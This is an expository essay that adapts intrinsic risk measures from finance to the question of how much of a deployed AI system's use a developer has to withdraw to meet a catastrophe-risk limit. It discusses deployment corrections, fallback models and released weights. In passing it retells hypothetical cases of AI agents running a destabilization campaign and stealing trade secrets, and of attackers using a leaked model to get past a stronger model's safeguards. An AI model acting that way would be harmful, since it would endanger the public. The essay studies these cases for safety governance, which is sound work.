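# Proportional risk measures for scaling back deployed AI systems

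## Adding capital or selling part of the position: two measures of financial risk

In mathematical finance, a risk measure is a rule that assigns a number to an uncertain financial position. Banks and insurers use these numbers to determine how much capital they need against future losses, and regulators base their requirements on them. Since the late 1990s, the number has usually been the smallest amount of outside capital that would make a risky position acceptable. In *Intrinsic risk measures*, Farkas and Smirnow (2016) proposed a fraction instead. Their intrinsic risk measure is the smallest share of a position that the holder must sell and reinvest in something safer to make the whole position acceptable.

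A fraction of this kind might also be useful for AI. A company may run a system that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and quite possibly no sum of money would make that chance acceptable. The company could still run less of the system. Deciding how much less is similar to deciding how much of a portfolio to sell, which the intrinsic measure calculates. The result depends on assumptions about prices, safe assets and the meaning of "acceptable", which are easiest to see in finance, where they come from.

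### Positions, acceptance criteria and eligible assets

The theory uses two dates, today and a later date T. A position is anything held between them that may lose value, such as a portfolio of shares or an insurer's whole business. Its price today is X_0, and its uncertain net worth at T is X_T. Net worth is what remains after subtracting all the holder's debts, so it can be negative.

Take a position with a price of 100 today. With probability 98% its net worth at the later date is 106. With probability 2% it loses 50, in the sense that the holder ends up owing 50, so X_T = −50. (A fall from 100 to 50 would be a much milder case, since the holder would still own something.)

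An acceptance criterion is the rule that separates tolerable positions from intolerable ones. Mathematicians write it as an acceptance set, the collection of all outcomes X_T that pass. The only requirements are that some positions pass, some fail, and any position that does at least as well as a passing one in every possible future also passes. Artzner, Delbaen and Koch-Medina (2009), in *Risk Measures and Efficient Use of Capital*, start with the criterion and derive the risk measure from it. They call whoever sets the criterion the supervisor, a term meant to cover a company's own board as much as an insurance regulator. Suppose the supervisor here accepts any position whose probability of ending below zero is at most 1%. The example position fails because its probability is 2%.

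The last element is the eligible asset, the safer asset in which the holder may put money to repair a failing position. It costs S_0 today and pays S_T later. Cash is the simplest choice, with S_T equal to S_0 if interest is zero. The eligible asset does not have to be risk-free. Artzner and his co-authors complain in the 2009 paper that people misquote the founding work as requiring a risk-free asset. They add that "risk-free" is a relative notion, because for a firm with debts in two currencies, it is unclear which currency's safe bond should count as risk-free.

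### The capital to add

The founding work is Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. Its approach was to measure risk by the cost of repair. In the general form that later authors use, the measure is

ρ(X) = inf{m : X_T + (m/S_0)S_T is acceptable}.

Here m is the amount of outside money used to buy m/S_0 units of the eligible asset, which pay (m/S_0)S_T. The holder keeps the original position at full size. The symbol "inf" means the smallest m that makes the combined position acceptable (strictly, the greatest lower bound of all such m). Measures of this type are called monetary risk measures.

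Adding m in cash turns the example's bad outcome into −50 + m. Any m below 50 leaves a 2% chance of ending below zero, and m = 50 removes it, so ρ = 50. A position that already passes has a ρ of zero or less. If ρ is negative, its size is the amount of money the holder could take out and still pass.

Artzner and colleagues called a measure coherent if it has four properties. A position that does better than another in every future never needs more capital than the other. Adding some of the eligible asset lowers the requirement by the amount spent on it. Doubling a position doubles the requirement. Two positions held together never need more capital than the same two held separately.

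The two best-known criteria come from two monetary risk measures with cash as the eligible asset. Value at risk at level α is the least capital that brings the probability of ending below zero down to α:

VaR_α(X) = inf{m : P(X_T + m < 0) ≤ α}.

Expected shortfall at level α is the average of value at risk over all the levels from zero to α:

ES_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_β(X) dβ, with β running from 0 to α.

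A position passes either criterion if the corresponding measure is zero or less. The supervisor's 1% rule above is a value-at-risk criterion. In the example, both measures equal 50 at the 1% level because value at risk is 50 at every level β below 2%. The measures differ when the worst losses are much larger than the other bad losses. Suppose that in half of the bad cases the holder owed 5,000 instead of 50. Value at risk at 1% would still be 50, since adding 50 in capital would leave exactly a 1% chance of ruin, but expected shortfall would be 5,000.

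Value at risk also lacks the last of the four coherence properties, which expected shortfall has. Both measures appear in rules such as the Basel Accords for banks and Solvency II for European insurers (Laudagé 2022, *Good Deal Bounds for Option Prices under VaR and ES Constraints*), but it remains disputed which one regulators should prefer. Laudagé cites a theorem of Wang and Zitikis in favour of expected shortfall, which shows that it is the only measure satisfying four economically motivated axioms. Under one of these axioms, positions that suffer their large losses in the same stress scenario get no discount. He also cites an argument against expected shortfall by Koch-Medina and Munari, that its use can lead firms to more extreme risk profiles.

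### The fraction to sell

Raising 50 is simple on paper. In practice investors may refuse, particularly if the firm already looks shaky, and ρ contains nothing about where the money comes from. The 1999 paper mentioned another way out in passing: "one remedy may be to alter the position." Farkas and Smirnow built their measure on that remark. With λ for the share of the position sold, they define

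R(X) = inf{λ in [0,1] : (1−λ)X_T + λ(X_0/S_0)S_T is acceptable}.

Without adding outside money, the holder sells a share λ of the position today for λX_0, spends all the proceeds on the eligible asset, and keeps the remaining 1−λ.

In the example with cash, the bad outcome becomes (1−λ)(−50) + 100λ, or 150λ − 50. It reaches zero at λ = 50/150, so R is one third. The holder keeps two thirds of the position, which would leave a debt of 33.3 in the bad state, and has 33.3 in cash to pay it.

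Selling part of the position satisfies this criterion only if the holder keeps the proceeds to cover the remaining position's debt. If the holder sold a third and gave the money away, the remaining two thirds would still end below zero with probability 2%, and the supervisor would still reject it.

The fraction to sell also depends on the position's current price. If the outcomes stay the same but buyers will pay only 50 for the position today, the fraction rises to 50/(50 + 50), or one half. The capital needed is still 50, since ρ does not depend on X_0. The definition also assumes that the holder can sell any fraction of the position at today's price, which is why Laudagé describes the measure as one for liquidly traded positions. A bank that has to sell quickly, to buyers who know it is in a hurry, would need to sell more than R.

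A holder can sell in stages. Farkas and Smirnow prove that after selling a share α, with α no larger than R, the holder still has to sell (R − α)/(1 − α) of the resulting mixture. If the holder in the example first sells a fifth, the next step is to sell a sixth of the mixture. This leaves four fifths times five sixths of the original position, which is the same two thirds as before. Under the usual criteria, if selling R is enough, selling any larger share is also enough.

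### The formula that links the two measures

One third is 50/(100 + 50), and this is no accident of the numbers. It holds whenever the criterion is scale-free, meaning that every positive multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable. (The acceptance set is then a cone.) Value-at-risk and expected-shortfall criteria are both scale-free, since multiplying a net worth by ten never changes whether it is below zero. Farkas and Smirnow's central theorem is that for such criteria

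R(X) = ρ⁺(X) / (X_0 + ρ(X)),

where ρ⁺ is ρ if that is positive and zero otherwise.

The proof takes a few lines. If the acceptance set includes its own boundary, a position is acceptable exactly when its ρ is zero or less. So the task is to find the smallest λ for which the mixture (1−λ)X_T + λ(X_0/S_0)S_T has a ρ of at most zero. The part of the mixture in the eligible asset cost λX_0, and it lowers the capital requirement by exactly that amount. The other part is the original position scaled by 1−λ, and under a scale-free criterion its requirement scales in the same way. The mixture therefore has

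ρ(mixture) = (1−λ)ρ(X) − λX_0.

This is at most zero when ρ(X) ≤ λ(X_0 + ρ(X)). For a failing position, ρ(X) is above zero, and dividing by X_0 + ρ(X) gives the formula. For a passing position, λ = 0 is enough. Conversely, if R is below 1, a failing position has ρ = X_0R/(1−R).

For a fixed price X_0, ρ/(X_0 + ρ) rises whenever ρ rises, so R and ρ rank equally priced failing positions in the same order. The difference is that ρ gives the amount of capital to add, while R gives the fraction of the position to sell. The two measures can rank positions with different prices differently, because R depends on capital relative to size. For instance, a position priced at 1,000 that needs 60 of capital has a higher ρ than the example but a much lower R, about 6%. All passing positions get R = 0, however comfortably they pass.

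Under a scale-free criterion, the fraction to sell does not depend on the position's size. If the holder had ten times the example position, the price would be 1,000 and the capital needed 500, and the fraction would still be a third. An absolute limit makes the fraction depend on size. Suppose the supervisor forbids any outcome worse than a debt of 10. With cash, the example position then needs 40 of capital, and the fraction to sell is 4/15, about 27%. A position twice as large would need a sale of 30%, and one a fifth as large would pass without any sale. For the example position, the formula would give 40/140, about 29%. A criterion is convex if any blend of two passing positions also passes. Farkas and Smirnow prove that for convex criteria that accept a net worth of zero but are not scale-free, the formula is only an upper bound on R, as it is here.

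The calculations so far assume that the probabilities are known, which is optimistic. For convex criteria, Farkas and Smirnow also express R as a worst case over probability models. In the simplest case, with a scale-free criterion and cash, the position has an expected loss L under each model on a list, and R is the largest value of L/(X_0 + L), or zero if every L is negative. The holder therefore sells enough to make the position acceptable under every model the supervisor is willing to consider. For expected shortfall at 1%, the list contains every model that multiplies the original probabilities by at most 100. Under the most pessimistic of these, the 2% event is certain, the expected loss is 50, and R is again a third.

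### When no amount of capital is enough

Unlike cash, many assets pay different amounts in different futures. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (Farkas, Koch-Medina and Munari, 2013) developed the theory for eligible assets that can fail, such as bonds whose issuer may default. If the eligible asset is a bond that pays nothing in exactly the state where the example position loses, the bad outcome is −50 + (m/S_0) × 0 = −50 for every m. No m satisfies the definition, so ρ is infinite by convention.

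The intrinsic measure stays finite with the same bond. After a fraction λ of the position is sold, the bad outcome is (1−λ)(−50), which is negative until λ reaches 1, where it is zero. So R = 1, and the whole position must be sold and the proceeds held in the bond, which may end up worthless but leaves no debt. If the bond pays back part of its price in the bad state, the change from a good asset to a useless one is gradual.

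| Payment in the bad state, per 1 invested | Capital to add (ρ) | Fraction to sell (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cash) | 50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

Farkas and Smirnow regard this as a main advantage of their measure. They argue that an infinite capital requirement is of little use to a manager, whereas an R of 1 describes something the manager can do. That is fair, but an R of 1 can mislead because it does not show whether the problem is the position or the asset chosen to make it acceptable. In the 2013 paper, Farkas and colleagues explain that an infinite ρ means the chosen asset is not an effective means of making that position acceptable. In the example, the problem is the bond, and a holder who was allowed to use cash would sell only a third of the position.

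When losses are bounded and the criterion is scale-free, an eligible asset avoids the problem if and only if it would still pass the criterion if it paid some small fixed amount less in every future. In that case, ρ is finite and R is below 1 for every failing position. Otherwise, some positions have an infinite ρ and an R of 1. The bond that is worthless in 2% of cases passes because it never ends below zero, but if it paid a penny less, it would end below zero with probability 2% and fail.

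A bond can meet the value-at-risk criterion with room to spare and still leave the holder in debt. Suppose another bond costs 1, pays 1.04 in most futures and defaults completely in a quarter of the bad cases, a total probability of 0.5%. Under the 1% value-at-risk criterion, this bond looks slightly better than cash, because the capital needed is 50/1.04, or about 48, and the fraction to sell is about 32%. The holder would still be in debt in the 0.5% of cases where the bond and the position fail together, but the criterion permits this because the probability is below 1%. Under expected shortfall at 1%, the capital needed roughly doubles to 96 and the fraction to sell rises to 49%.

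Farkas, Koch-Medina and Munari (2012) prove in *Capital requirements with defaultable securities* that there is no optimal eligible asset. Artzner and colleagues had shown in 2009 that, for coherent criteria, no single asset gives a lower requirement than another for every position, except in trivial cases. A mixture of assets can do better than any one of them, most obviously for a firm with debts in several currencies.

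The capital requirement can also be infinite when the added capital is cash, if losses have no upper bound. In a variant of the example, the debt in the bad 2% of cases varies in size, and the probability of owing more than x is 1/x for any x of 50 or more (2% at x = 50, as before). The probability of owing more than 100 is then 1%, so value at risk at the 1% level is 100, and that criterion requires selling 100/200, or half, of the position. Value at risk at any level β below 2% is 1/β, and the average of 1/β over levels down to zero is infinite, so no finite amount of cash makes the position pass under expected shortfall.

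Selling part of the position does not help either. After the sale of a share λ, value at risk at level β is (1−λ)/β − 100λ. Its average, the expected shortfall, is still infinite for every λ below 1, because any positive share of an infinite expected shortfall is infinite. Only a complete sale works, so R = 1. Farkas and Smirnow do not prove this step, since they consider only positions with bounded outcomes, where cash always gives an R below 1. *Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (Hlavinová, Rudloff and Smirnow, 2023) restates the definitions for unbounded losses but requires the average loss to be finite, which rules out an infinite expected shortfall. The definition of R still applies here, but the results are uncomfortably far apart, since with the same position, cash and 1% level the holder sells half under value at risk and everything under expected shortfall.

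### When the fraction does not exist

R cannot be infinite, but it can fail to exist. The most the holder can do is sell everything and buy the eligible asset. If even that is unacceptable, there may be no λ that works. Suppose the supervisor demands a net worth of at least 120 in 99% of cases, as a minimum capital rule might. Selling the whole example position leaves only 100 in cash, which fails the requirement, but adding 170 of outside capital would meet it.

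Farkas and Smirnow give two conditions, either of which rules this out. The first is that the criterion is scale-free, so any amount of an acceptable eligible asset is acceptable. The second is that the criterion accepts a net worth of zero, in which case it also accepts the eligible asset, because that asset's payoff is never negative. They advise care with stricter criteria that regulate size, and suggest applying R only to positions above some minimum price, which would be 120 in the case just described.

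### Mixing positions

Supervisors generally want a risk measure to reward diversification, or at least not to penalize it. For R, the relevant property is quasi-convexity, which means that a blend of two positions never requires a larger sale than the worse of the two. Farkas and Smirnow prove that R has this property when the acceptance criterion is convex and accepts a net worth of zero.

R does not satisfy ordinary convexity, the stronger property that a blend never requires selling a larger fraction than the average of the two holders' fractions. Suppose one holder has the example position, with R equal to one third, and another has already sold a third of the same position, so that R is zero. An equal blend of the two is five sixths original position and one sixth cash. It requires a sale of one fifth, which is more than the average of one sixth. This happens because the measure applies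 one fraction to the whole blend, so the holder must also sell a fifth of the cash, which only exchanges cash for cash.

R is not even quasi-convex under a value-at-risk criterion, because that criterion is not convex. For example, suppose two positions are each priced at 100, and each pays 106 except in its own 1% event, when the holder owes 206. The two events never coincide. Each position passes the 1% rule, so neither requires any sale. A holder with half of each owes 50 with probability 2% and has 106 otherwise, which is the example position. Diversification has therefore raised R from zero to a third. Expected shortfall at 1% gives more sensible values of R, about 67% for each position separately and a third for the blend.

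### Less capital for the same return

Farkas and Smirnow also argue that their intrinsic approach is more efficient because it requires less capital for the same performance. The arithmetic is right. In the example, the intrinsic approach puts 33.3 into cash and the monetary approach puts in 50, and in general X_0R is never more than ρ under a scale-free or convex criterion. The return in the good case is 4% under both approaches. After selling one third, the holder has 100 invested and ends with 104, and after injecting 50, the holder has 150 invested and ends with 156.

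How useful this is depends on what the holder wants. The holder gains 4 in money after the sale and 6 after the injection, because the sale removes a third of the profitable position. Farkas and Smirnow prove that, under a scale-free criterion, the position after the sale is a smaller copy of the position after the injection, here exactly two thirds of it. It therefore ties up less capital and earns the same percentage return. So the holder saves capital by choosing a small repaired position over a large one. For criteria that are convex but not scale-free, they prove that the sale ties up less capital, but not that the returns are equal.

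### Outside capital combined with partial sale

Real firms can often do some of each. Laudagé, Sass and Wenzel (2022), in *Combining multi-asset and intrinsic risk measures*, merged the two approaches into what they call a multi-asset intrinsic risk measure. They divide the position into a part the firm could sell quickly, with price M_0 and later value M_T, and a remainder N_T that stays put. The remainder might include buildings, shares pledged against a loan, or a stake in another company that the firm does not want to give up. With a single eligible asset the measure is the smallest m for which

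N_T + (1−κ)M_T + ((m + κM_0)/S_0)S_T

is acceptable for some κ between 0 and 1, where κ is the share of the sellable part that the firm sells. The full version allows several eligible assets. The calculation reduces to something familiar: for each κ, find the ordinary capital requirement of what is left, subtract the sale proceeds, and then take the κ that gives the lowest figure.

Suppose only a fifth of the example position can be sold. Selling that fifth brings in 20 and leaves a possible debt of 40, so another 20 has to come from outside. If the whole position could be sold, the combined measure would be −100, meaning that the firm could sell everything and keep the proceeds. The combined measure counts only outside capital as a cost. The intrinsic measure instead minimises the amount sold and assumes that no outside capital is available.

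Laudagé's dissertation, which includes this research, gives a numerical example. A simplified insurer holds cash and two stocks against uncertain claims, must pass an expected-shortfall criterion at the 0.5% level, and may sell only the first stock. In simulations with a million scenarios per setting, the best share of that stock to sell depended heavily on the correlation between the two stocks. When they tended to rise and fall together, the insurer did best to sell all of the first stock. It did best to sell some of it when the correlation was near zero and none when the correlation was strongly negative, because the first stock then protected the insurer against falls in the second. Selling a risky holding can therefore raise the capital requirement if that holding offsets another risk.

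The combined measure is more flexible, but it loses quasi-convexity. Laudagé constructs two firms that can both reach acceptability under a convex criterion without outside capital. One has to sell a large fraction of its sellable assets to do so, while the other can sell only a small fraction before it fails. If the firms are merged in equal parts, no single fraction works for both, so the merged firm needs outside capital. The restriction to one fraction causes this, and Laudagé suggests allowing different fractions for different holdings, much as Hlavinová and colleagues use a separate fraction for each bank in a network.

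## Applying the measure to a deployed AI system

To apply R to an AI system, a developer needs counterparts to the five parts of R's definition: the position, its price today, the act of selling, the eligible asset and the acceptance criterion. AI has no real counterpart to the price or to the money a sale brings in, and this changes the results a good deal.

The position is an AI system in use over some period, such as a year, and X_T is the good its use has done by the end of that period, minus the harm. In finance, X_T is the holder's net worth. Here it has to cover society as a whole, because most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who neither own nor use the system. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also separate risks to society from risks to the company, and deal only with risks to society. They note that limits on risk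 typically count only harm, and that benefits matter when deciding how strict a limit should be.

The price is harder to apply to an AI system, because no market exists in which a developer could sell a tenth of a chatbot's queries along with the risks they carry. A developer can still measure the system's size by its exposure, meaning the amount of use through which it can cause harm, counted in miles, queries, users or actions. But a price makes all the parts of a portfolio comparable, while different units of exposure can give different results. If half of a service's users send only a tenth of its queries, cutting them off withdraws 50% of the use measured in users but 10% measured in queries.

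The developer withdraws use instead of selling, for example by turning away queries or closing accounts, and λ is the fraction withdrawn. In the financial example, selling a third of the position was enough only because the holder kept the proceeds to pay the remaining debt. A developer that withdraws a third of its service receives no proceeds and loses revenue, so it has less money to compensate anyone harmed by the other two thirds. The closest equivalent to proceeds is the freed computing capacity, which the developer can use to run something safer.

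The safer replacement is the counterpart of the eligible asset. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe how developers could respond to dangers discovered after release, and suggest an older model, ordinary software or human operators as fallbacks for safety-critical customers. Often there will be no replacement at all. Farkas and Smirnow require an eligible asset whose payoff, S_T, is never negative, and an AI system's replacement may not meet that condition. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths. In that case S_T is negative in some futures, and even a complete withdrawal may be unacceptable.

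The acceptance criterion carries over most easily, because safety engineers already use the term "risk acceptance criteria". However, their idea of a repair is narrower. Capital makes a bank's position acceptable by covering its losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows an international safety standard in reserving "mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, which excludes transferring the risk to someone else. Under that definition, withdrawing use can count as a repair, but insurance cannot.

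### Why a scale-free criterion gives all or nothing

Suppose the developer replaces withdrawn use with nothing, and the gap in service does no harm, so S_T = 0. The mixture in the definition of R becomes

(1−λ)X_T + λ(X_0/S_0) × 0 = (1−λ)X_T.

The price no longer appears in the expression (1−λ)X_T. If this outcome passed a scale-free criterion for some λ below 1, multiplying it by 1/(1−λ) would show that X_T passes too. So a system that fails at full use also fails at every smaller nonzero amount of use. At λ = 1 the outcome is zero, which passes as long as the acceptance set includes its boundary. R is therefore 0 for a system that passes at full use and 1 for a system that fails.

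Suppose the example position from finance were an AI service. It does 106 units of good with probability 98% and 50 units of net harm with probability 2%. The supervisor allows at most a 1% chance of net harm. Withdrawing half of the service changes the outcomes to 53 and −25, and withdrawing nine tenths changes them to 10.6 and −5. The chance of net harm remains 2% until the developer withdraws the whole service.

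In the financial theory, "nothing" is an eligible asset that is worthless in every future, a more extreme case than the bond that was worthless only in the bad one. Farkas and Smirnow prove that it can never meet a scale-free criterion with the necessary margin. If it did, the criterion would also accept a small certain loss, then every multiple of that loss, and therefore everything.

Several real safety rules are scale-free in this sense. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft type that breaks this rule still breaks it after airlines ground nine tenths of the fleet, because grounding cuts flight-hours and expected failures in the same proportion. Maritime regulators have used a ratio, the amount of benefit to society that outweighs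 the risk of one death. Halving a ship's use halves both the benefit and the risk, so the ratio stays the same. An all-or-nothing answer is sensible under such rules because they test whether a product is safe enough to use at all. To decide how much to use a product, a developer needs a different criterion, a different account of what withdrawal does, or a replacement that is better than nothing.

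### A limit on total harm

A supervisor could drop the scale-free criterion and set a harm limit, such as a maximum expected harm of H per year. If the expected harm at full use is L and falls in proportion to use, the remaining harm is (1−λ)L, and the smallest sufficient withdrawal is

λ = 1 − H/L.

If a medical advice system is expected to cause 50 deaths a year and the limit is 20, the developer must withdraw 60% of its use. A fraction that meets the limit exists whenever zero harm is within the limit and withdrawal itself causes no harm.

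The size of the service now matters. A service twice as large must withdraw 80%, and one a fifth as large can continue in full. Farkas and Smirnow show more generally that multiplying a position by some factor affects R exactly as dividing the acceptance set by that factor would, so doubling a service has the same effect as halving its limit. The measure therefore favours small developers and gives large ones a reason to split up. Three firms that each ran a third of the medical service would each expect about 17 deaths and pass, although the total would still be 50. To prevent this, a supervisor would have to divide one limit among all the firms.

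A limit on expected harm suits harms that add up over many uses, such as road deaths, fraud or bad medical advice. A limit on the worst possible outcome is less helpful when one use could cause the whole catastrophe. If a terrorist could start a pandemic with the help of a single conversation, halving the number of conversations would not halve the size of the pandemic. Under a rule that no possible outcome may involve more than 10,000 deaths, the developer of such a system could not comply by reducing its use, short of ending it altogether.

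### Fewer chances of the same catastrophe

Halving the number of conversations would still make that pandemic less likely. Suppose people use a system N times a year, and each use has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. After a withdrawal of λ, N(1−λ) uses remain. The probability that all of them are harmless is (1−p) multiplied by itself N(1−λ) times, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

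P = 1 − (1−p)^(N(1−λ)).

If the supervisor allows a yearly probability of at most α, setting P equal to α and taking logarithms gives

λ = 1 − ln(1−α)/(N ln(1−p)).

For small x, ln(1−x) is close to −x, so when the risks are small

λ ≈ 1 − α/(Np).

If Np is already below α, no withdrawal is necessary.

If an AI system is used a billion times a year and each use has a one in 100 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk Np is 1%. Under a limit of 0.1%, the developer must withdraw 90% of the use, leaving 100 million uses a year. The exact formula gives 89.995%. Dividing the limit by the yearly probability to find the share of use to keep becomes less accurate as the risk grows. For a system with a 50% yearly risk and a limit of 10%, the developer must withdraw 85% of the use, but this shortcut gives 80%.

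A rule that caps the probability of catastrophe is scale-free, meaning that it ignores the size of the loss. Partial withdrawal can still satisfy such a rule here because it no longer turns X_T into (1−λ)X_T. Halving a portfolio holding halves the holder's loss whenever the portfolio fails, whereas halving an AI system's use leaves about half the chance of it causing the entire loss. So this λ is not R as Farkas and Smirnow define it, and their theorems do not automatically apply. The two share only the question of how small a withdrawal would be enough.

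The calculation also suggests that a rule may work better if it caps the number of uses instead of requiring a fractional cut. The developer can keep α/p uses, which is 100 million in the example regardless of demand. If demand doubled to two billion uses, the fraction to withdraw would rise to 95%. If a regulator ordered a one-time cut of 90% and then let the service grow, the service would soon exceed the limit again, while a cap of 100 million uses would continue to work.

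The formula relies heavily on the assumption of independence. A flaw shared by every copy of a model would violate that assumption, and cutting most of the model's use might then remove little of the risk.

### Moving use to a weaker model

A developer may be able to serve withdrawn users with a weaker model. Let p_s be the probability that one use of the strong model causes a catastrophe, and p_w the lower probability for the weak one. If a fraction λ of the N uses moves to the weak model, the yearly risk is approximately

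N(1−λ)p_s + Nλp_w.

Setting this equal to α and solving for λ gives

λ = (Np_s − α)/(N(p_s − p_w)).

Suppose the yearly risk would be 1% if the strong model handled all the uses and 0.1% if the weak model did, and the limit is 0.2%. Then λ = (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1), or about 89%. With everyone on the weak model, the risk is 0.1%. Moving everyone to the strong model would add 0.9 percentage points, but the limit allows only 0.1 more, so one ninth of the use can stay on the strong model.

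Without a replacement, the developer would have to withdraw only 80%. The fallback model makes the withdrawal larger because it carries some risk too, but nobody loses service entirely.

A solution exists only if Np_w ≤ α, so the weak model must meet the risk limit when it handles all use. If its yearly risk at full use were 0.3%, switching entirely to it would still exceed the 0.2% limit. The developer would then also have to turn some users away, and could serve only two thirds of all users with the weak model alone.

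This formula has the same structure as the one from finance. Under a scale-free criterion, R equals ρ/(X_0 + ρ) for a failing position, and an amount X_0 of the eligible asset has a capital requirement of −X_0. In both cases, the fraction is the excess of the position's risk over the limit, divided by the difference in risk between the position and its replacement. The financial asset has the advantage of negative risk, because its payoff covers losses on the rest of the portfolio. A fallback model covers no such losses, so its risk is at least zero. If p_w = 0, the fraction becomes 1 − α/(Np_s), the result for plain withdrawal, which equals 1 if α is also zero.

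O'Brien and colleagues give an example of such a split. If there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer keeps the model available to a list of safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Exempting those users makes sense if losing the stronger model would put lives at risk. For a hospital that relies on the system, the risk from a worse replacement may be higher than p_s, in which case moving the hospital to the previous generation would increase the total risk.

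### Which restrictions a fraction can express

Developers have many ways to restrict a system besides cutting the volume of use. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five kinds in their framework for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The last column of the table restates each kind in terms of the formulas.

| Kind of restriction | Examples | In the formulas |
|---|---|---|
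| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications | A higher λ |
| User-based restrictions | Blocking some users, or serving only approved ones | A separate λ for each group of users |
| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications, limits on access to tools | A separate λ for each kind of use, or a lower p |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters, limits on autonomy, no fine-tuning by users | A lower p |
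| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, destroying the model | λ = 1 |

Access frequency limits come closest to a simple fraction, but even they do not cut everyone's use in proportion. A cap of 100 prompts an hour doesn't affect a user who sends 50. The rate of use can also affect what a system can do. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly prompt limit after a long period of safe use. Users had been building agents, programs that call the model repeatedly to pursue a goal, but the old limit stopped these agents a few minutes into every hour. Under the new limit the agents work, and some soon run a campaign to destabilize a small country while others steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company then restores the old limit for all but its safety-critical customers. In a case like this, p depends on how intensively people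 use the system, so the lower limit may reduce the risk by much more than the share of prompts it removes.

A single fraction for all users is wasteful when a small part of the use carries most of the risk. With separate groups, the condition becomes

N_1(1−λ_1)p_1 + N_2(1−λ_2)p_2 + … ≤ α.

In the earlier example, a billion uses carry a yearly risk of 1%, and the limit is 0.1%. If 10 million of those uses, perhaps detailed requests about virology, carry nine tenths of the risk, the developer can bring the risk down to 0.1% by withdrawing only these, which is 1% of the use instead of 90%. This is the AI version of Laudagé's suggestion to sell different fractions of different holdings.

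The dangerous 1% is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easier to identify than people who reach a model through another company's application. Dangerous users may also try harder than others to keep their access. In a second hypothetical case, attackers use a leaked model to get around the safeguards of a stronger one and obtain a method for developing airborne rabies. The company that runs the stronger model considers keeping it available to approved customers, but decides on a complete shutdown because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue. The formula for independent uses assumes that a 90% withdrawal removes 90% of the dangerous uses, but here such a withdrawal might remove hardly any. O'Brien and colleagues also note that users who lose access may switch to a competitor, where they would still pose a risk.

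Capability restrictions reduce p, so λ does not describe them. They can have the same effect on the total risk as withdrawal, because that risk depends on the product N(1−λ)p. An output filter that stops nine in ten catastrophic outputs reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, as a 90% withdrawal would, and most users would never notice the filter. If the filter stops only half of them, the developer still needs an 80% withdrawal to reach 0.1%. A developer would normally want to reduce p as far as it can first, then calculate λ for the remaining risk.

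### Released weights

The framework in *Deployment corrections* covers only models that people reach through an interface the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models such as BLOOM and Llama 2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They call the restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable".

In the formulas, λ is stuck at zero for every downloaded copy. The situation resembles the one that Laudagé, Sass and Wenzel studied, in which a firm can sell only part of its position. Let N_h be the number of uses on the developer's own servers and N_r the number on released copies, with the same p for both. The developer can withdraw only from N_h, so the condition is N_h(1−λ)p + N_rp ≤ α, and

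λ = 1 − (α − N_rp)/(N_hp).

The developer can meet the limit only if the released copies alone stay within it. The earlier system had a yearly risk of 1% and a limit of 0.1%. If downloaded copies account for 5% of its use, the developer must withdraw about 95% of the remaining use. If they account for 20%, the copies carry a risk of 0.2%, and switching off every server the developer owns would not be enough. Assuming the same p for released copies is probably too generous, since people who run their own copy can remove its safeguards.

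A developer therefore has to settle the question before release, when nobody knows how large N_r will become. A theft or leak of the weights has the same effect as a release, but the developer does not choose when it happens.

### Where the limit would come from

All of these formulas need a value for α. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI call such a value a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. When they wrote in 2024, AI companies did not appear to have any. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures become necessary.

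Other industries do have numerical limits, but they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. For an AI system with a 1% yearly risk of such an accident, the choice of limit hardly matters, because even the most lenient one requires withdrawing 99.99% of the use. The choice matters much more for a system with a yearly risk of one in a million, where the most lenient limit requires no withdrawal and the strictest requires withdrawing 99.999% of the use.

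Some regulators use two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, many industries require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that operators keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a supervisor applied these limits to an AI system with a yearly risk of one in 1,000, the developer would have to withdraw 90% of the use, however much people lost by it. Whether it had to withdraw more, up to 99.9%, would depend on the size of that loss.

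A supervisor also has to decide what α covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period. The supervisor also has to choose a baseline. For risks that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually apply to the increase that a system causes, and it is unclear whether to measure that increase against a world with or without competitors' systems. If several other companies' systems already provide dangerous help, one more system may add very little. Each developer could then calculate a λ near zero even though the combined risk was far too high. Koessler and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which every company is reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

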